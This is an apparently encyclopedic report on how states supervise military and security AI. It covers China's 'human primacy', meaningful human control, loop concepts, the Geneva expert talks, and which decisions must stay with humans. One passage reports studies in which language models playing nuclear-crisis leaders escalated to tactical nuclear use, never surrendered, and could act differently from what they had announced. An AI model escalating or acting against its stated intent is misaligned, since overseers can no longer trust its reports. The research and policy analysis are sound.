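# How states supervise military and security AI, and the principle that humans lead machines

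## What "humans lead the machine" means and where the principle comes from

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, guide drones and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Many governments say that people must stay in charge by setting the aims, making the decisive choices and answering for the results. China's government calls this rule 由人主导, literally "led by humans", and officially translates it as "human primacy". On 11 March 2026, China's Ministry of National Defense published *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, a short statement of the rule by its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin. He was answering a question about reports that US forces had used AI heavily against Venezuela and Iran and that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports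 that this demand was behind the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic.

The Chinese and English versions of Jiang's answer differ. Only the English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must come under human control, and Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) included that addition for readers abroad. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) translates the Chinese phrase as "human-led", which is closer to the original but less strict than "human control", since a commander leads a battalion without controlling each rifle. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University, control in ordinary Chinese usage requires a clear and accurate assessment of the thing controlled and the ability to correct its course.

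The gap probably doesn't support much of a conclusion, because China's Ministry of National Defense had already taken the stronger position in Chinese. In November 2023 its spokesman, Wu Qian, said he wanted the weapons concerned to stay under human control permanently, according to the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023).

Jiang objected to letting AI affect war decisions "excessively", which concedes that it will affect them. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Human primacy is a rule for armed forces that are adopting AI, and Beijing does not offer it as a reason to stop adopting it.

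### How the Chinese position developed

The idea predates the slogan. In December 2021 China submitted a paper to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus-based UN treaty of 128 states under which diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked states to keep weapon systems under human control and try to ensure "human suspension at any time". It also asked them to treat a human as "the final subject of responsibility", set up an accountability mechanism and train operators, and it warned against fielding technologies too early where the consequences could be serious.

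Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023, and China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate it (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The initiative deals mostly with civilian AI. In its only sentence on armed forces, the ministry calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude". The ministry also demands that AI always remain under human control and that people be able to review, monitor and trace the technology, but it addresses both demands to research and development bodies.

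China addressed military AI again in April 2025, in response to a General Assembly resolution on the subject. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the points about final responsibility and human control under the heading of a "people-centered approach" and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. The phrase "human primacy" does not appear in the English text of any of these three documents.

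The principle appears in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025. In one sentence, the office wrote that human primacy must be upheld and that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. Those are separate claims, since an officer could believe that people win wars, as Mao Zedong argued in 1938, and still let software select targets. The next sentence is more useful to someone designing an institution: humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapons stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

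The 2021 requirement that a person be able to suspend a weapon at any time, the most testable item in the series, is missing from all the later texts. China does not name an office in any of the four texts that would check whether humans lead, or say what such an office could stop. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as part of an effort to shape global rules and contest American behaviour. The March 2026 statement fits that reading, since Jiang discussed American conduct and gave no detail about any Chinese system.

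### The rival formulas

Other governments, and the groups that campaign against autonomous weapons, want something similar and word it differently.

| Formula | Who uses it | Who must decide | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human primacy (由人主导) | China | "Humans", with no rank or office | Military uses of AI in general, including war decisions | Not stated; the 2021 paper wants suspension possible at any time |
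| Meaningful human control | Civil society, from 2013 | The people who direct an attack | Each individual attack | At first the last stage of targeting; later the weapon's whole life |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | United States | Commanders and operators | Force used by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not stated; the design must leave room for it |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The Geneva talks | Not settled by the phrase | The use of autonomous weapons | Depends on the context |

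The American phrase about "appropriate levels" of judgment dates from a U.S. Department of Defense directive issued in November 2012 and reissued in 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment. Its many exceptions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

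In the same month of 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in 2013 the British group Article 36 gave campaigners the phrase "meaningful human control". The choice between "judgment" and "control" has mattered to negotiators ever since. For example, a soldier who fires a homing missile at a tank has judged the target and the moment but has no control over the missile in flight. This may satisfy a requirement for human judgment, but whether it satisfies a requirement for control during the attack depends on how long the missile flies and what else it could find.

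*致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (朱, 乔 and 苏, 2023), written for Tsinghua University, tries to explain why states line up as they do, using 21 interviews with delegates and observations from six sessions of the Geneva expert group. It reports that the United States told the group in 2018 that no fixed level of judgment suits every case, citing air-defence systems that help people aim at incoming munitions. The United States and its allies prefer voluntary good practice. Thirteen developing countries, including Argentina and the Philippines, want binding law that would make weapons predictable, reliable and explainable enough for control to be meaningful. 朱 and colleagues attribute the split to unequal research capacity, unequal resources for negotiating (some poorer states send one delegate, or an intern) and memories of great powers testing weapons on other people's territory. They also note that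 the vagueness of "human control" has been useful because it gave every side room to explain its own position.

Vagueness is less useful in a statute. A 2026 Senate defence bill would forbid the US military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. The underlying policy may also change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language repost of a Bloomberg report, mentions a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons.

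### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A person in the loop must authorise the use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When the human is out of the loop (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight.

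A Patriot battery, the American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can operate under different degrees of human control with the same hardware. In semi-automatic mode, the radar and computer find and rank a threat, but a soldier has to approve the launch, so the soldier is in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires at what it classes as a threat unless the soldier stops it, so the soldier is on the loop. The human would be out of the loop if nobody sat at the console or if the console had no way to halt a launch.

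American planners expect to move along this scale. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on Bloomberg's reading of the document, reports that the planners foresee a shift from systems in which a human starts the action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both accounts can be true, since the passage describes the future and the official was describing the present. The word "critical" does not specify which decisions involve a human.

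Bode objects to the loop vocabulary itself. She argues that putting a person at the end of a process can produce control in name only, because it ignores what that person needs, knows or tends to overlook when working with a machine. It also draws attention away from earlier choices, such as how engineers prepared the data. She would rather ask how much human agency, the capacity to decide and act, remains across the whole process. That question suits a researcher better than a supervisor, who needs a narrower one that can be answered when deciding whether to approve a system. The narrower question should still cover the earlier stages.

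### Weapons, advisers and agents

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode meets this definition when it fires without anyone intervening. Bode reserves the term for systems with the human off the loop, which would exclude the supervised battery. Chinese experts have proposed still narrower traits for an "unacceptable" class of autonomous weapon, including that no one can terminate the weapon once it is active. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the definition as a gap in policy because of such disagreements. A government can keep a promise to control all its autonomous weapons by defining very few weapons as autonomous.

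A decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or courses of action for a person to accept or reject, and does not use force itself. Bode distinguishes software that organises data, software that predicts, and software that recommends what to do. Human leadership is easiest to lose with software that recommends, because a person still approves the decision but the machine has already narrowed the options. Standalone decision-support software seems to fall outside the American directive, which applies only to weapon systems.

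AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through a chain of steps, using other software as they go, without asking for approval at each step. An agent may support a decision or carry one out, so it can serve as an adviser or a weapon. According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of agents for commanders, and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. However, one approval at the end may cover dozens of intermediate choices that no one reviewed. Chinese specialists also worry about agents. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed how to reduce their risks in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

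### The duties that the law already imposes

All of the formulas build on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL puts three duties on anyone who attacks, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the three duties in substance.

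Software can help with distinction, which means telling military targets from civilians and civilian objects, at least when the target is a tank or a radar. Proportionality is harder to delegate because it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan, which is not available to the weapon.

The protocol addresses its precautions to people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine cannot hold a legal duty, breach it or stand trial for it. The U.S. Department of Defense likewise requires the persons who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. China's term "final subject of responsibility" expresses much the same idea. In practice, a state cannot show that anyone complied with the law if no identifiable person made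 the judgment it requires.

### Social governance

China's approach to making sure that such a person exists borrows from the domestic idea of "social governance" (社会治理), a term that the Communist Party adopted in 2013 in place of "social management". Companies, experts, associations and the public take part under the leadership of the party and the government. TC260, a Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, applied this pattern to civilian AI in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which combines "government oversight, industry self-regulation, and public scrutiny" and gives tasks to research institutes, service providers, users and industry associations.

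Outside oversight is much weaker for military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed technology companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals as partners in governing AI security in its 2021 paper, but the paper gave them no right to inspect weapons or see test results.

In a wider sense, social governance means that government, armed forces, companies, experts and the public share supervision, so that no authority is the sole judge of its own systems. It differs from the Chinese sense in that outsiders can block a decision, as a legislature can by withholding money. An expert panel that a ministry may ignore only advises. Governments reasonably object that much of the evidence is secret and that too many vetoes can leave a force slower than its enemy. Secrecy is a reason to clear a few outsiders to see the evidence, but it does little to justify leaving the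 judgment to the office that wants the weapon.

### A test for human leadership

Comparing a state's wording with its practice is slow because the formulas differ in so many ways. A more direct way to judge any system is to ask whether a named person has the authority, information, time and means to refuse.

The person must be identifiable, by name or by a post that one individual holds at a given time, because nobody in particular is responsible for a duty assigned to "humans" in general. Authority means that the rules allow this person to say no and that superiors will not punish a reasonable refusal. Information means knowing what the system is about to do and why, and being able to check this against something other than the system's own output. Time means having long enough to weigh that information before the effect becomes irreversible. The person also needs the physical and technical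 means to intervene, such as a switch, a working link, and a weapon that responds to a stop command. A comment article in China Daily in September 2024 came close to several of these conditions when it called for interfaces and feedback that keep operators informed so that they can intervene in time.

The soldier at a Patriot console in automatic mode has the authority and the means to stop a launch, but may have only a few seconds to do it, and most of what the soldier knows comes from the radar and software whose output is in doubt. That soldier probably fails the test. The officer who ordered automatic mode an hour earlier may pass it, because that officer could find out which friendly aircraft were due in the sector and could have left the battery in semi-automatic mode. For that battery, the change of mode is the decision that needs supervision, and the officer is the person to record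 as having made it.

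## Deciding which decisions a human must make

When an officer puts a Patriot battery into automatic mode, that one decision lets the battery fire without further human approval. A state that wants humans to lead machines must identify decisions like this in advance and write them down. These are its reserved decisions, which only a human may make under law or policy, whatever the machine recommends.

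Each decision reserved for a human needs a trained person with enough time, and an office that reserves everything will soon have officers approving hundreds of items a day without reading them. The case for reserving a decision is strong when nobody can undo a mistake, when the choice means weighing things that can't be measured in the same unit, or when somebody must later answer for it in a court or a parliament. Delegation makes more sense when the task is narrow, time is short and engineers can measure the system's error rate, but many military decisions fit both descriptions.

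### Going to war

Hardly anyone proposes letting software decide whether to go to war. Constitutions give that decision to a government or a parliament, and there are too few comparable cases to test a system on.

But a war can begin without such a decision. Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed patrol boat into disputed waters with permission to return fire, and the boat mistakes a warning shot for an attack and sinks a foreign vessel. A boat under attack can't wait for a cabinet meeting, which justifies letting it shoot down an incoming missile on its own. But sinking the ship that launched the missile is an attack on another state's forces, and it can usually wait the few minutes needed to reach a commander. The entry on the list should therefore cover both the decision to open hostilities and the peacetime rules about what a machine may shoot at, which a minister can sign months ahead.

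### Using nuclear weapons

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would use far more than five. This is the standard example in favour of a human decision, and it's a good one because his reasoning drew on things the satellites did not measure.

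The argument for delegating nuclear retaliation to a machine is that missiles can arrive within minutes and the first strike may kill the leaders who would order a response. A system that could retaliate without them would also make a surprise attack less tempting. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch.

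Governments have mostly favored keeping people like Petrov in nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Neither side offered a way to verify this or said where "the decision" begins, so the
 statement could be read narrowly to cover only the order to fire. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. That wording also covers the early-warning system and the software that briefs a president.

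In December 2024 the US Congress said in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, with well over a hundred states in favour. Russia voted against it, and so did the United States, even though Congress had endorsed the principle.

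A state that never meant to remove the human from the last step gives up little by promising to keep one there. It is harder to control what the human reads before that step, and language models may end up writing some of it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how such models reason in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

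At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or chose to accommodate its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. The deadline result seems the most useful for a supervisor, because a ministry that tests an AI adviser in calm conditions may learn little about how it behaves in a crisis.

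Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. Payne did not have people play the same game for comparison, his list of moves included nuclear use from the start, and his rules sometimes made an action more violent than the player had chosen, to simulate accidents. The 95% therefore does not estimate any real-world rate. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They found that the models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

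This evidence suggests reserving more than the launch order for humans. A human should also confirm any warning of attack, using at least one source that did not pass through the model. The evidence does not show that a model would start a nuclear war, and nobody in authority proposes to let one do so.

### Attacking people and attacking objects

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly or whose behaviour or effects their users can't predict. It asked states to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are "military objectives by nature". Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation a two-tier approach.

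Its main practical argument concerns people whose legal status changes. The law protects a soldier once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons cannot read the contextual signals as a human does. A soldier's status may also change after someone has activated the weapon but before it fires, when nobody is watching.

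Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also argues on moral grounds that killing a person needs a justification, and that an algorithm that cannot recognise a human being as a bearer of rights cannot supply one. Artillery gunners also kill people whom nobody has looked at individually, but somebody chose which trench to shell and when, and can explain why. People who send out a weapon that searches for anyone matching a profile may be unable to say whom they meant to kill. WGCU's report describes how a swarm could, in theory, attack everyone who speaks a certain language.

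Russia's delegate argued for delegation at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the argument more fully, saying that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, while a machine that does not need to protect itself can hold its fire for longer. The argument is serious, but much of the benefit comes from better aim and more patience after a person has chosen the target, and a state can have both while still requiring a person to make that choice. Showing that machines would also choose targets better would require trials comparing them with trained soldiers, in scenes that include people surrendering, and Russia cited no such trials.

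Decisions to attack objects are easier to delegate than decisions to attack people. A warship or a tank is a military objective by nature, wherever it stands, and sensors can often recognise it. A bridge or a warehouse becomes one only through its use, location or purpose, so a commander has to judge whether it is one at the time. The ICRC's proposed limit follows this difference fairly closely. It would stop autonomous weapons from searching for people, though they could still kill people inside a target, such as a tank's crew.

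Even an easily identified object can be a bad target. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gives the example of a loitering munition, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. The radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use, he explains in *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, an AFP interview reposted by Head Topics. A human must therefore still decide where and for how long the weapon may search, even if nobody approves the final dive.

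### Whether a human is too slow

The usual objection to reserving attack decisions for humans is that they take too long to decide. This is plainly true for a warship defending itself against missiles. A missile that flies at twice the speed of sound and appears 25 kilometres away arrives in under 40 seconds, and several may come at once. Sailors supervise the defensive system but do not approve each shot. Gisel accepts this and considers the risk relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures.

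Speed is only part of why that case is acceptable. The target is a missile, few civilians are near, and the attacker determines how quickly the defender must respond. The arrangement still isn't safe everywhere. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft.

Without those conditions, the argument is much weaker. An infantry unit looking for enemy soldiers in a town usually chooses when to attack, and it will rarely lose the battle by waiting half a minute to see whether a man is raising his hands. A drone swarm attacking a position does force the defender to react quickly, but the defender can respond by shooting at the drones, which are objects rather than people.

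The objection is harder to answer when the enemy jams the radio link, because the drone then cannot get its operator's approval. The operator can still pick the target before the link fails and let the drone fly the last stretch alone. That won't work when the target is out of sight at launch, so a force that obeys the rule will give up some attacks that a less scrupulous enemy would make. The objection is also harder to answer when the enemy's machines find and hit targets in seconds, because the side that waits for people loses. This is a fair argument for automating detection, navigation and defence. But if it justified letting machines target people, it would also justify removing every human check, since any check takes longer than none.

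### What the Geneva experts agreed

The most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into rules comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the CCW. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft of 18 December 2025. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report, which UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible instrument.

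The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. Otherwise, entering a target type such as "tanks" would make almost any weapon non-autonomous.

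Paragraph 25 of the adopted report refers instead to a combination "operating together" that is "capable of" doing these things in a way that results in loss of life. The chair thought the new phrase conveyed the same meaning in words that delegations would all read the same way. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the change may matter more than the chair allowed. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside the old wording, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a second confirm it and a third system fire, and the roles can change from hour to hour. Sari suggests that each of these could count as part of an autonomous weapon under the new wording.

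Before the group adopted the report by consensus, the chair also gave an interpretation, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that a system qualifies based on what it is capable of doing, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. A Patriot battery therefore seems to qualify even while its crew has it in semi-automatic mode. This interpretation makes it harder for a government to define its own weapons out of the category.

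He also said that a particular enemy formation that planners have picked is a "specific group of targets", but a class within which the system itself chooses, such as any armoured vehicle, is not. A weapon that selects targets within such a class still falls within the characterisation. This distinction resembles the one between the artillery officer's trench and the profile, and it is probably the most useful one for anyone drafting a national list.

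#### The prohibitions and the measures of control

Most of the December draft's prohibitions restated existing law. The draft barred states from using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and from directing one at civilians. It also prohibited use where the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, which gives engineers something to measure in tests. It did not ban weapons that target people.

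For everything else, the draft relied on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states *should* take to secure it. They can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They can also ensure that the system does not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission, and that someone can deactivate it in time.

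In the earlier example of the loitering munition, a commander approves a search for one type of radar within a ten-kilometre square, for two hours, with no more than two strikes. She has not seen the radar, but her approval is meaningful because she can find out what else is in the area and judge what two strikes there might do. If the munition can extend the area when it finds nothing, she has approved an attack on a place she never considered. The other limits therefore depend on the limit on changing parameters, and a state that adopts only one of these measures should probably adopt that one.

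The deactivation measure is weaker than it looks, because the draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A weapon that destroys itself after two hours would satisfy it, even if no human could recall the weapon.

#### What changed by September

The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as diplomats, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch described it afterwards.

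| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 | Who pointed to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Visible in the chair's and delegates' statements |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate or limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition | Brazil, ICRC |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful systems | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | No such paragraph | Austria, Cuba, Chile and others |
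| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without a human | No such limit | France, Norway |
| Review after a system changes | States should review significant changes | No such provision | Ireland, France |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them within the chain of command | No reference | Human Rights Watch, Ireland |
| Design and development | Covered along with use | No reference | Human Rights Watch |

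Brazil told the September meeting that all earlier versions had mentioned predictability, reliability and traceability. The December draft does not use those words, though it includes related ideas such as anticipating effects. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland located the terms in the chair's draft of 5 June, and Peru and Chile were still discussing them on the afternoon of 3 September. They were gone a day later. In another United Nations transcript, one delegate had warned during the debate that the terms have separate technical meanings, and wanted systems to be only "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable. Defining the terms would have addressed that concern better than dropping them.

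Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The timing only partly supports this complaint. The chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer late, on the morning of 3 September, but the dispute over it was old and the paragraph had already gone through numerous versions. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed it because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

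The limit on mission parameters fits Austria's description better. On 4 September, in the last public session before the evening meeting that adopted the report, Turkey was still stating for the record how it understood the paragraph about parameters that a human had authorised. The following week France and Norway listed the limit among the things missing from the report, so it seems to have been dropped in the final hours.

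Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and outsiders can't easily check who asked for which cut because the chair had moved the paragraphs on the human role into informal talks. France and the United States said some of the missing items, including the review of modified systems, needed more work.

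What remains in the September report is still useful because it affirms that control and human judgment are necessary for compliance with the law, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Norway regretted that the report lists only some of the measures that keep humans in control, and the ICRC regretted that it offers general principles where developers and users need operational guidance. A state that wants a working checklist should start from the December draft and treat the September report as the minimum that rivals could accept. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the Review Conference of November 2026 extended the talks for two years without opening negotiations on binding rules.

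### How states read the human role

The phrase that remained, "control and human judgment", seems to be a compromise. "Human" modifies "judgment" but not "control". Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations found the proposed wording insufficient.

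The American wording is defensible because the law of war judges commanders by what they knew at the time, and courts can examine good faith and care. The United States has also long denied that autonomy dilutes responsibility. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) says that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people do not escape responsibility for decisions by using autonomous weapons. The weakness of the wording is that good faith concerns the operator's state of mind. An officer who sincerely trusted a bad system would have acted in good faith, and the wording does not require that anyone could have stopped the weapon.

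Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but says that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control, and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Some flexibility makes sense because armies differ, and a rule written for a destroyer will not suit an infantry platoon. But if each state also judges whether its own methods are good enough, it could approve any weapon it wanted.

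Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC does not demand constant control of missile defence either. The Turkish reading becomes a problem only if a state takes it to mean that no duty applies between launch and impact. Italy's summary, that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", also leaves open whether any duty applies during that period.

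China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva group instead describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five traits: they are lethal, no human intervenes during the whole task, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Critics object that this bans only a weapon no sensible commander would use. If a system must have all five traits to be unacceptable, adding an off switch is enough to make it acceptable.

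China can reply that the same paper also sets rules for acceptable weapons, which must remain under human control, comply with IHL and allow humans to suspend them at any time. On suspension, this is stricter than the December draft. A narrow ban with strict conditions on all other weapons could be a sound design, but only if somebody enforces the conditions, and China's paper leaves that to each government. Without enforcement, most systems would be as unrestricted as the critics fear.

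### Decisions that the Geneva text leaves out

The Geneva report covers lethal weapons and applies the law of armed conflict. Cyber operations, detention and surveillance mostly fall outside the report, so a national list of decisions that a human must make has to cover them.

#### Offensive cyber operations

Defenders have a good case for delegating decisions to software. An intruder can spread through a network in minutes, and a technician can usually reverse the damage done by software that disconnects infected machines. The case is weaker for attacks on someone else's network, because the effects may spread beyond the target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine, reached shipping and drug companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate.

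Attackers want delegation too, since an AI agent inside a foreign network may have only seconds to exploit an opening and no safe way to contact its operators. A sensible division would let software act freely on the state's own systems but require a human decision for three things abroad: the first disruptive action against a target, any move to a network that the approval did not name, and anything likely to interrupt a civilian service such as power or hospitals. An agent that reaches the limit of its approval should stop, even if it loses the opening. This is the same rule as the limit on mission parameters, applied to networks instead of a geographic area.

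#### Detention

A detained person can ask why they are being held, and someone must be able to answer. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, and calls for a review every six months if possible. A risk score is not such a reason, because it measures how closely a person resembles others rather than anything that person did.

Another problem is that dangerous people are rare, so even an extraordinarily accurate tool would mostly flag people who aren't dangerous. Such a tool might catch 99% of dangerous people and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else. In a population of a million with 100 dangerous people, it would flag 99 of them and 9,999 others, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be dangerous.

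Software can still find contradictions in a file or flag overdue reviews. A state could even let it bring forward a detainee's review, provided that only a named official may order or prolong detention. At least for the detainee, a needless review is a less serious error than a needless detention, because it wastes an afternoon rather than months.

#### Surveillance

No agency has enough people to watch every camera or read every intercepted message, so requiring a human to approve each act of collection would end most collection, which some people would welcome. Delegating these decisions to software can even protect privacy, if the software discards irrelevant messages that an analyst would otherwise read.

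The decisions worth reserving for humans come before and after the software sorts the data. A human should decide whether to start watching a named person or a whole population, and should state the purpose. A human should also decide whether the results can be put to a more serious use. For example, phone-location data that an agency gathered to count people crossing a border may later help to pick someone for arrest or for a strike. The software may treat this as another query on the same database, so unless the rules require a new approval, the last human decision will have been to approve the border count.

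## Choosing who supervises

If the rules require a new approval before border-crossing data can be used to help pick a target, a supervising body has to notice when no one has asked for that approval. A supervising body is any office with a duty to approve, inspect, stop or investigate security uses of AI. These bodies follow five broad models.

| Who supervises | Example | Who appoints the supervisor | What it can see | What it can stop | To whom it answers |
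|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The armed forces | US senior review of autonomous weapons | The president, with the Senate's consent | Secret designs and test results | A weapon's development or fielding | The defence secretary |
| A central executive body | China's party commissions; a US presidential task force | The national leader | Whatever ministries hand over | Anything in China; nothing so far in the US | The national leader |
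| A parliament, auditor or court | The US Government Accountability Office | Voters, the legislature or the state, depending on the body | What the law lets it demand | Money (parliaments) or unlawful acts (courts) | Voters or the law |
| Companies under outside audit | The White House Accord of 2026 | The company | The company's own models and controls | The release of its own model | The company's board |
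| Experts, users and civil society | Google staff and Project Maven | Nobody | What officials publish or insiders reveal | Nothing directly | Members and the public |

The United States uses all five at once and publishes more about them than most states, so it supplies many of the cases below.

### The armed forces supervise themselves

Armed forces are the obvious first choice to supervise military AI because they hold the secrets and understand the weapons. The most detailed public procedure is the senior review in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is also the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

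1. The service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs a senior review. Four kinds do not: semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by hitting incoming objects, supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. A working group of officials gives advice if the service asks for it.
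2. Before formal development, three people must approve: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area or else stop or consult its operator, and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review.
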